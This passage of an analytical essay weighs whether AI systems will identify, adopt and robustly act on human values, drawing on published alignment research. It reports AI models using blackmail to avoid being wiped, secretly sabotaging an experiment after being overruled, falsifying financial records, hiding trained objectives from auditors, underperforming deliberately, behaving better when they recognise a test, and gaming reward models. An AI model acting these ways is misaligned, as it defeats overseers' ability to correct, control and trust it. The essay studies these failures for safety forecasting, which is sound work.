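If one of them takes 210 bits and needs 0.05 bits less correction per label than human values, it overtakes human values after 200 labels, while politeness is still ahead of both. It passes politeness after 400 labels. There is therefore no window in which human values lead.

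Wentworth called this a great explanation and said it was exactly why he expected alignment by default to fail, even if natural abstractions exist. When someone asked whether it was the reason for his 10–20% estimate, he replied that the probability basically came from there and still felt about right.

Better predictive models could make the problem worse, because the training that gives a model a compact concept of human values also gives it compact concepts of opinion polls, flattery and companies' instructions to raters. If the rating process took 300 bits to describe instead of 1,200, the original window would end after 2,000 labels. Forecasters who raise the representation estimate because models have become better at predicting people should therefore consider lowering the identification estimate.

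Another commenter suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, which might be easier to find than human values, but didn't expect the idea to work. In the example above, removing the 210-bit concept would restore the window from 500 to 20,000 labels. But researchers would have to remove every such concept, since any that remained could take the place of the ones they removed.

Choosing the labelled cases carefully seems more promising. If politeness and human values disagree in only 1% of ordinary cases, then 99% of ordinary labels don't distinguish them. Researchers who labelled only the disagreements could rule out politeness with about a hundredth as many labels. But raters may also make most of their mistakes in these cases, which would close the window sooner. Giving raters plenty of time and information would help, and this is more practical with a small set of labels.

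### How much data pretraining can save

Kosoy restated Wentworth's argument in a way that doesn't depend on neural networks or natural abstractions. An AI receives a long stream of observations but only occasional labels. If the rule behind the labels is complicated, learning it from the labels alone takes a lot of them, but the AI needs far fewer if the rule is simple given what it has learned from its observations. Kosoy was confident that somebody could make this argument rigorous.

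A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information. If a rule takes 100,000 bits to specify from scratch, learning it therefore takes at least roughly 100,000 labels. If specifying it takes only 200 bits given a pretrained model, as few as 200 labels could be enough (these figures are also invented). Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but some are still necessary.

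More labels wouldn't remove Kosoy's worry about hostile hypotheses. An AI might consider a hypothesis that contains an agent with its own aims, and that agent might predict everything correctly until a wrong prediction would benefit it most. Kosoy's example is a hypothesis in which the AI's user is like an actor in *The Truman Show*, whose real values are completely alien and who only pretends to be human because he is in a simulation. This hypothesis predicts all the user's behaviour as well as the truth does, so the difference per label in the arithmetic above is zero, and no number of labels can rule it out.

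Wentworth partly agreed, but thought there were good arguments that such hypotheses wouldn't matter much. A hostile hypothesis begins with limited influence over the AI and permanently loses some whenever it departs from its best prediction. Unless something in the world lets it gain influence by predicting accurately, it will eventually have none. Kosoy replied that a hostile hypothesis could use its limited influence for a single irreversible action, such as making the AI modify itself into something openly hostile.

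She thinks some AI designs could defend against this by asking the user whenever the leading hypotheses conflict strongly. This is harder when the AI is learning values, because two hypotheses can match on everything observable and differ only in the values behind it. The AI might also corrupt the user's answers.

Kosoy seems right that Wentworth's reply doesn't cover this case, since it relies on bad hypotheses making bad predictions. But a hypothesis that fits the data as well as the truth does can still be less probable because it takes longer to describe. If describing the simulation and the pretence takes 40 more bits than describing the truth, the odds against that hypothesis are about a trillion to one, however many labels arrive. Nobody knows how many extra bits it would really take, and a trained neural network doesn't consider every possible hypothesis as an idealised learner would.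 A forecaster could reasonably lower the estimate slightly for hostile hypotheses under the weak statement of success, and by more under the strict statement, where a single error could be permanent.

### Learning judgements from a few examples

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) ran an early experiment on how much data good representations save. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each action was. They also asked people and a range of language models, up to GPT-4o, how similar the actions were.

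Simple learning programs then used each model's similarity judgements to learn the moral ratings by trial and error. Each program could make up to 1,000 attempts across 25 of the actions, and received a noisy version of the human rating after each attempt. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions without further feedback.

Programs that used more human-like similarity judgements chose better actions and made fewer immoral choices, both while learning and on the new actions. A model's ability to judge how similar the new actions were to the familiar ones mattered most. In separate simulations, using a representation that was too unlike the human one was worse than using none.

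Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, and mostly found the same pattern. The exception was an action's difficulty, where human-like representations gave no significant advantage on new actions. They suspected that difficulty depends too much on the individual. As a check, they rewarded programs for choosing actions with longer descriptions, and human-like similarity judgements weren't the best for that task.

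These results support Kosoy's argument that a suitable representation reduces the number of labels needed. They provide little evidence about when the window closes, because the correct answer was defined as the average rating and the only errors were random. A program that had learned "what these raters say" would have received a perfect score. The ratings also came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, who may agree with each other more than people in general do.

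### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test whether interpretability tools identify what a model is pursuing by training a model to pursue something specific and asking others to find out what it is. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this with a model they had trained to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal that objective. Four teams of auditors investigated the model without being told the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. In another 2025 exercise, however, teams that could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

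Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and nobody can repeat the test on people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, trained them not to confess, and used an AI agent as the auditor. The behaviours included flattery, deferring to users who are wrong and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

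The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied text openings for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than this tool, even in their best cases.

The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Some models had learned a behaviour from invented documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. Activation-based tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but slightly lowered it on the models with stronger training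 against confession.

Finding relevant evidence was often easier than interpreting it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features found features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In another test, steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads. Researchers looking for human values could have the same trouble, because a tool might highlight the right representation without giving them a reason to choose it over similar ones.

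Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that damage from training can also distort these tests. When they retrained 80 released models with a gentler method, the models recovered much of their general ability and wrote more naturally. In the models whose general abilities improved most, the "logit lens", a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, also tended to become better at revealing the hidden rule. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better on models with better general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Tests on damaged models may therefore underestimate this tool.

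Other side effects make tests too easy. Wang and colleagues found that training on invented documents can leave obvious traces in a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems developed more diffusely.

### From planted behaviours to human values

These success rates don't translate directly into a probability for the identification condition. The auditors were looking for a behaviour, and each planted behaviour can be described in a sentence. Someone using the learned-model approach is looking for what a model has learned about other people, which is probably much more complicated and has many similar concepts that could be mistaken for it. An auditor can also make ten guesses and have a judge check them. There is no correct description of human values to check guesses against, and a system that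 has to act on one concept can't use ten.

Finding human values should be easier than finding the hidden behaviours in two respects. The researchers had trained the models to hide those behaviours, and there is no obvious reason a predictive model would hide its concept of what people want. A search for human values could also use labelled examples, which the auditors did not have for the behaviour they were looking for.

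Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that finding human values is about as hard as finding a planted behaviour, and uses a 50% success rate for that case and 10% otherwise. Her estimate is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

If better tools raised the success rate for planted behaviours to 80%, the estimate would rise only to 31%. Most of her uncertainty is about whether the tests resemble the real problem, and more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

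A closer test would plant several similar concepts in one model. A commenter under *Alignment By Default* asked whether there were any real examples of Wentworth's window. To look for one, researchers could train a model on writing from an invented society whose members care about one thing, say they care about another and praise a third. They could then fine-tune copies of the model on different numbers of ratings from simulated raters with known biases, and check which concept each copy had picked up. If the copies picked up the society's real values across a wide range of rating counts, and the range stayed wide in larger models, that would be a good reason to raise the identification estimate well above 22%. If the copies went straight from crude concepts to predicting the raters as the number of ratings grew, the estimate for Wentworth's default scenario should fall below his 10%.

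## Whether the trained system acts on the values it represents

Even if a model contains a usable representation of human values, and the data or tools pick it out, the finished system might act on something else. A con artist, similarly, understands trust and knows what his victims care about, but uses that knowledge to rob them. The adoption condition requires that the system act on the values it represents.

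*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that recognised its plan as possible blackmail and carried it out anyway. In a simulated company, the model read emails showing that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. It reasoned that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but called this an ethical grey area and went ahead because its instructions had given it the goal of serving American interests.

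### What Barnett's argument settles

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of the alignment problem look easier than researchers at MIRI once expected. Yudkowsky had illustrated the problem with a genie that takes wishes literally. When a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, the genie throws her out. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would have understood that he wanted her alive and unhurt.

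GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask it which outcomes are good. Barnett thought people would soon be able to use a successor's answers as an explicit value function, about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. This claim goes further than saying that the system understands human values, since a system that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about people. MIRI researchers had expected getting such a value function from a model to be difficult. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

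In Barnett's paraphrase, which he admits is a caricature, MIRI replies that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them. He quotes Soares as having long said that most of the problem is "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda made a similar point by noting that people use contraception even though they know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Barnett accepts that caring is a separate problem, but says MIRI used to treat both problems as hard. In a 2017 talk, for instance, Soares said the critical work was both designing a way for AI to learn values and making sure the system was correctly connected to the result.

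Regardless of who believed what in 2017, Barnett's evidence raises the probability that models represent human values in the everyday sense and that people can elicit them by asking. The contraception example shows why this doesn't automatically make models more likely to adopt those values. But answering honestly is a behaviour, so if GPT-4 reports its judgements truthfully and usually does what people mean, training has already connected some of what it represents to what it does. This is modest evidence for adoption, mostly from conversations in which the system gave up nothing by behaving well.

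### A rule that models recognise and break

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In February 2026, one critic of alignment by default argued that jailbreaks are a good test of whether models adopt simple values. The critic considered only unmistakably harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. Refusing them requires only the simple rule of not helping people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm. The rule appears many times in the training data, developers reinforce it heavily, and skilled researchers have worked on it for years. If models readily adopt human values, the critic argued, they should have adopted this one, yet people keep finding ways around it, often within days of a model's release.

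The critic concluded that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce refusals in cases like those in training but fail elsewhere. The critic saw this as more than a weakness against hostile inputs, because the models seem to represent a request as harmful even while they comply with it.

Some input will defeat almost any system. A commenter gave encryption as an example. Anyone with the correct password can defeat it, but people trust it because the password is so hard to find. On this view, how hard it is to find a jailbreak matters more than whether one exists. According to the critic, jailbreaks have remained easy to find.

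### Deceived systems and other characters

Another commenter replied that a system can be deceived without lacking values. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys an alien planet because adults have led him to believe he's fighting a simulation, which doesn't show that he has no conscience. Some jailbreaks also work by giving the model a false account of the situation in which helping would be the right thing to do. A third commenter thought these jailbreaks were evidence that the model has adopted the values it represents, since a moral excuse can only work on a system that responds to moral reasons.

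The reply works only for jailbreaks that rely on deception. If somebody persuades a man to commit a murder he knows is wrong, without threatening or paying him, we'd call the man unethical, not gullible. The commenters disagreed about how many jailbreaks resemble this case, though one suggested that records of real attempts could settle it.

A further reply is that one language model can play many characters. Developers train it to play a helpful assistant, but some inputs bring out a different character with different aims. Asking whether the model itself is aligned would then be like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The critic answered that people need the whole system to be safe, whichever character is responding. Adoption therefore has two parts:

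P(adoption) = P(the assistant has good values) × P(it stays in charge | it has good values).

The critic considered jailbreaks strong evidence that the assistant doesn't stay in charge, but only weak evidence that it lacks good values. The commenter who had raised the point about characters agreed that the assistant doesn't stay in charge reliably enough. Hostile inputs and long emotional conversations with people in poor mental health can displace it.

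Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has an 80% chance of having good values and that those values then have a 40% chance of staying in charge of what it does. The probability of adoption is 32%, and most of the room for improvement is in the second factor. The second factor also depends on who uses the system. A research assistant open only to a company's own staff will face far fewer jailbreak attempts than a public chatbot. A forecaster should therefore give jailbreaks less weight under the weak statement of success than under the strict one, under which people would remove every restriction.

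### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can change a model's behaviour much more widely than its developers intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw but no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For example, when a user said she had had enough of her husband, it advised her to consider hiring a hitman. The rate of this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models.

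Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intentions matter more than the code itself. An assistant that secretly adds flaws to a trusting user's program looks malicious, and the model may learn to play a malicious assistant in general.

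In the emergent misalignment result, training on a fairly small dataset connected the model's behaviour to a broad concept of bad conduct that it had probably learned already. Wentworth's default scenario needs the same kind of step with a better concept, so the result is some evidence that training can produce adoption. It also shows how easily later training can undo a developer's work, so a forecaster should become less confident that adoption will survive further training.

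Models that become harmful after training on wrong answers or insecure code can tell harmful from harmless well enough to recognise the change in themselves, yet they still give harmful answers. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or the insecure code. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the worst of ten answers to each prompt. The average score rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on the trivia answers and to 0.39 after training on the code. The models also rated themselves as more harmful, and across 15 models the self-ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

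The researchers then retrained the trivia models on correct answers. Measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43, while the models' self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model recovered well, but the smaller ones rated themselves as much less harmful than they were. Anyone relying only on the self-ratings would have thought that the retraining had worked.

### Teaching the reasons

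The blackmail scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study that put models from several developers in simulated situations where they could benefit from doing harm. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of later work on the problem, reports that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour mostly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted largely of conversations, whereas in the test Claude acted on its own with tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In one variant, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the trained assistant is one of several characters the model can play and doesn't always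 control the model's behaviour.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on roughly 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations closely resembling those in the test. The average rate of misbehaviour across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used transcripts in which the assistant also explained its decision in terms of its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, so the explanations seem to account for most of the difference between the two results.

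Next, the researchers tried training on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. About 3 million tokens of these (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts, which had reduced misbehaviour to roughly 1%. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution for it.

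The advice experiment is some of the best evidence for adoption, because advising someone on a copyright dispute is very different from deciding whether to blackmail an engineer. A model that had only memorised which actions the testers disliked would have been unlikely to improve. The trained model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. But models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hasn't fully taken on the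 Claude character, and they found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5. This is close to directly observing a model that has learned what a character values but doesn't always answer as that character.

### When teaching values doesn't carry over

A similar experiment at OpenAI was much less successful. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They gave one version 230,000 documents about AIs that made good choices, gave another the same number about AIs that made bad choices, and skipped this stage for the third. All three then had training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

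On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On a wider range of conversational tests, the version that had learned about good AIs and the one that had learned about bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with no documents. When the models acted as agents, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly. On a benchmark of concern for human wellbeing, the version that had learned about bad AIs did better than the one that had learned about good ones. OpenAI had no good explanation, but suggested that any discussion of alignment might make the subject more prominent in the model and help it learn good behaviour later.

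Anthropic's documents described one character's values in detail, and its researchers then added some safety training, which OpenAI deliberately left out. Perhaps documents about values mainly affect what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect, in which two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they first learn from documents describing different intended behaviour. This would explain why the two companies' results differ, but their experiments also used different models, documents and tests, so it remains a guess.

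Training directly on good behaviour produced broader improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of data rewarding traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to an otherwise ordinary training mixture. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a comparison model with the same amount of training. When the researchers taught the traits using only health conversations, the model became less deceptive and less prone to cheating outside health. When they left health and science out of the trait data, the model still improved on health.

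This looks a lot like emergent misalignment in reverse. The model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, but just as responsive to helpful ones. It resisted harmful retraining better too, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't yet say how much of the resistance came from the beneficial traits.

Teaching a model values can have side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 15 values, one at a time. Training on positive values such as empathy made the models safer, but training on any of the values made them more validating and sycophantic. It also changed how often the models expressed related values, which Liu and colleagues found too. Training a system to be honest might therefore also make it somewhat more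 flattering.

All of these experiments measured behaviour, so they bear most directly on the weak statement of success. The middling statement also requires the system to behave well *because* it acts on a suitable representation of human values. To test this, researchers could train a model to be honest, disable its representation of honesty and see whether the honest behaviour disappears. They would also need to disable an unrelated representation for comparison, since almost any damage might make a model behave differently.

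### New situations, new failures

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original blackmail test, according to Anthropic. This score is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 itself, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such scenarios.

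In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that the earlier tests had missed. In one simulation, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory had objected to an experiment, and the project's leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in another 8. In one run, it arranged for the experiment to do nothing while appearing to succeed, and admitted this only when the leader asked directly. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but all of them sometimes intervened openly without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs, despite its perfect score on blackmail.

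These models appear to have acted on a value, since the experiment raised a concern about the welfare of an AI. But they did so against the decision of the people in charge. A forecaster using the weak statement, even one who sympathises with the objection, should count this as a failure.

In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had access to the laptop of a founder who was cheating his investors. In one run, the model sent the investors a misleading figure and removed a suspicious payment to the founder from the records, but refused to falsify the board minutes. In a second run, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud and then warned the investors, after the founder had told it to stop. The model acted differently in three runs of the same basic scenario, which makes it hard to believe that one stable set of values determined its actions.

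Lynch and colleagues designed these simulations to produce interesting failures and adjusted them using particular models, so their rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use or which model is safest. But Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic also found several problems when it assessed its own Claude 4 models during training, including harmful behaviour similar to blackmail and increased susceptibility to jailbreaks.

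### Counting failures and successes

People constantly bring AI assistants problems that no developer anticipated, and usually get reasonable help. Most of these interactions never become case studies, but Carlsmith argues that anyone who counts the failures must count these successes too. Many people became more worried about AI after Sydney, the erratic character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Carlsmith thinks they should have become somewhat less worried when later assistants mostly behaved well.

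Bayes' rule gives the size of each change. The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that a system has robustly adopted human values. She thinks there is a 50% chance of seeing failures like the ones above if it has, and a 90% chance if it hasn't. After seeing them, her estimate is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 0.19.

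She then considers the successes, such as good behaviour in unfamiliar situations and values that carry over from one domain to another. She gives them an 80% chance if adoption is robust and a 50% chance if it isn't, treating them as separate evidence from the failures:

(0.19 × 0.8) / (0.19 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.5) ≈ 0.28.

Her final estimate is close to her initial one. She would have arrived at 19% if she had counted only the failures, and about 41% if she had counted only the successes.

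The same figures also determine what she should have concluded if there had been *no* failures. The chance of seeing none was 50% with robust adoption and 10% without it, so her estimate would have risen to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

If seeing a failure would lower someone's estimate, seeing none should raise it at least a little, though the two changes needn't be the same size. Here, failures were likely either way, so seeing them should lower the estimate less than seeing none would have raised it. The jailbreak critic also allowed for unequal changes, and thought that an end to jailbreaks after years of patching would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

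Ten jailbreaks may all exploit one weakness, in which case the last nine add very little evidence. If the forecaster treated them as independent and applied the first calculation to each, her estimate would fall too far, from 30% to about 0.1%. Successes can overlap in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model improved on 44 benchmarks, but these aren't 44 separate confirmations, because several measure closely related behaviour.

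### When a system may recognise the test

Good behaviour is weak evidence that a system has adopted the values it represents if the system would also behave well without adopting them. A system that hasn't adopted them might behave well only when it recognises a test, and developers would see the same results as they would from a trustworthy system. In Anthropic's original study, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested and more when it stated that the situation was real.

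To see how much this matters, suppose that a system without robust adoption recognises a test 60% of the time and then always behaves well. The rest of the time, it behaves well in half of cases. Its chance of passing is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

In the example above, a system with robust adoption also had an 80% chance of passing, so a pass is not evidence of robust adoption, and the forecaster's estimate stays at 19% instead of rising to 28%. Training on cases that resemble the test causes the same problem, because it helps a system pass whether or not its values carry over to other cases.

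Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of the 20 laboratory runs. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model might also misbehave because it treats an artificial scenario as fiction and plays the villain, as Kutasov and colleagues think Claude may have done. So some failures in simulations are weaker evidence than they seem.

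Tests based on ordinary use are more informative. In one test from its midtraining study, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and selected ones that tended to produce deception. Each model wrote the next reply, and another model checked its reasoning for signs of deceit. A system would have much more trouble telling these conversations from its normal work than recognizing a test built around an invented company whose emails reveal an affair. The versions that had learned about good AIs and about bad AIs did about equally well.

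## Whether the representation holds up under optimisation

A diner who picks the best-rated of three nearby restaurants will usually eat well. If she searches the whole country for the highest rating, she may choose a restaurant whose only review came from a relative of the owner. The ratings are as accurate as before, but the wider search is more likely to select a restaurant whose rating is too high.

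A system may act on a representation of human values that matches people's judgement in every ordinary case but gives its highest scores to outcomes people would hate. The robustness condition rules this out. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that the condition holds, but how strong a reason depends on the kind of errors in the representation and how hard the system searches for high-scoring outcomes.

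### Independent errors

In the simplest model, each option has a true value V, and the system sees only a score S, which is the value plus an error X:

S = V + X.

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with an average of zero. Let c be the value's share of the variance in scores:

c = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The covariance of V − cS with S is Var(V) − c(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. When normal variables like these are uncorrelated, they are also independent, so learning the score tells us nothing about V − cS, and its average stays at zero. Therefore

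E[V | S] = cS.

If the value and the error have equal variances, c is a half, so on average half of any high score is luck.

The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. If V and X each have a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The winning option then has a score of about 3.5 and an expected true value of half that, or about 1.8. With 10,000 options, the winning score is about 5.4 and the expected true value about 2.7. Choosing with a perfect measure would give an expected true value of about 2.5 with 100 options and 3.9 with 10,000.

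If a score's errors are normally distributed and independent of true value, optimising the score harder still raises true value on average, but by less than the score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that, if such errors were the only problem, true value would never fall as the score rose. In their experiments it did fall, so real errors must be more harmful than this.

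### Rare, enormous errors

Some quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the gain from searching can vanish if errors have heavy tails and true values have sufficiently lighter ones.

For example, suppose V is still normally distributed, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. An option could score 20 through its value alone, with a probability of about 3 in 10⁸⁹, or through its error alone, with a probability of 1 in 400. It is also unlikely to get there by combining a high value with a large error. An option with a value of 3 needs an error of only 17, which is 1.4 times as likely as an error of 20, but only about 1 in 740 options has a value of 3 or more. Nearly all options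 with very high scores therefore have ordinary values and huge errors.

In this example, the expected value is about 0.8 for options that score at least 3, about 0.1 for those that score at least 20, and about 0.02 for those that score at least 100. A moderate search for high scores therefore gives better results than picking at random, while an extreme search gives about the same results.

Developers often try to prevent this by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

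D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x and P(x) is the new model's. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors defeat this penalty. In the example above, one output in a million has an error over 1,000. A model that raised this to one in a thousand would add about 2 to its average score at a KL divergence of about 0.006. If it instead raised errors of over a million from one output in a trillion to one in a million, it would gain as much for a KL divergence of about 0.00001. The penalty can be as close to zero as you like while the average score rises and the true value stays where it started.

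Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. A chatbot that gave the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of its responses would raise its average score by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search couldn't cover all possible texts, and later reward models could be different.

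Light tails are enough for a good outcome only if the errors are also unrelated to the value. Suppose that errors occur only in options whose value is within one standard deviation of the average, and that these errors have twice the spread of the values. Nearly all the highest scores then go to options in this range with large positive errors. However hard the system searches, it ends up with something at most one standard deviation better than average. Kwa and colleagues think that a link between error and value probably explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

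### Something missing

A representation can also leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score, because wellbeing in particular is very hard to measure.

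Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 (these values are invented). The system then shifts resources towards what it can score.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. Total value also rises at first, because the service was neglecting revenue and engagement, but it ends up lower than it started. Someone who tested the system only up to the midpoint would think the score was excellent.

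There is a simple argument that goods omitted from the objective end up at their minimum. If the objective counts revenue but not diversity, and the two compete for the same resources, the system can raise its score whenever diversity is above its minimum. It lowers diversity slightly and uses the freed resources to increase revenue. The highest-scoring outcome therefore has diversity at its minimum, even if the system isn't hostile to diversity.

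Pushing an omitted good to its minimum isn't always a disaster. If the law guarantees a decent level of wellbeing, for instance, the system can't push wellbeing below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad, and if at least one omitted good can fall far enough.

Giving a good too little weight can do much less harm than leaving it out. If the score in this example included diversity and wellbeing at half their proper weight, the system would still achieve a total value of about 19 out of a possible 20. This is somewhat encouraging for the learned-model approach, because human writing mentions nearly everything people value, whereas a list written by hand probably has gaps. But the result depends on each extra unit of revenue requiring a larger sacrifice of other goods than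 the last. If the system could trade wellbeing for revenue at a fixed rate, even slightly too little weight would drive wellbeing to its minimum.

### Mistaking means for ends

People often choose things they don't value for their own sake, which gives a model another way to go wrong. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a three-state example, adapted here to a hospital with invented numbers. A patient spends 998 days in ordinary life, worth 0 a day, then an unpleasant day in a waiting room, worth −1, and then has a treatment worth 1,000. The cycle repeats, so he averages about 1 a day.

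A model might infer from his choice to enter the waiting room that he likes it, and score each day there at 50. The full cycle would then score an average of only 1.05 a day, so a system that maximised the score would keep him in the waiting room forever, at a true value of −1 a day, the worst average possible in the example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that in cases of this kind even a slight confusion of means with ends is enough to cause this failure, if the treatment is valuable enough and the opportunities for it are rare enough.

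Van Roy also describes a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers trained a system on people's preferences between short clips of play. People preferred clips in which the player made progress towards the key, but the system climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

A language model probably understands that people sit in waiting rooms as a means to something else. It may be less clear about money, status and approval, which people seek partly as means and partly for their own sake. The distinction hardly affects predictions of what people choose in ordinary cases, so the training data may not settle it. But it would matter a great deal if a system could produce unlimited amounts of any of the three.

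### Reward models under pressure

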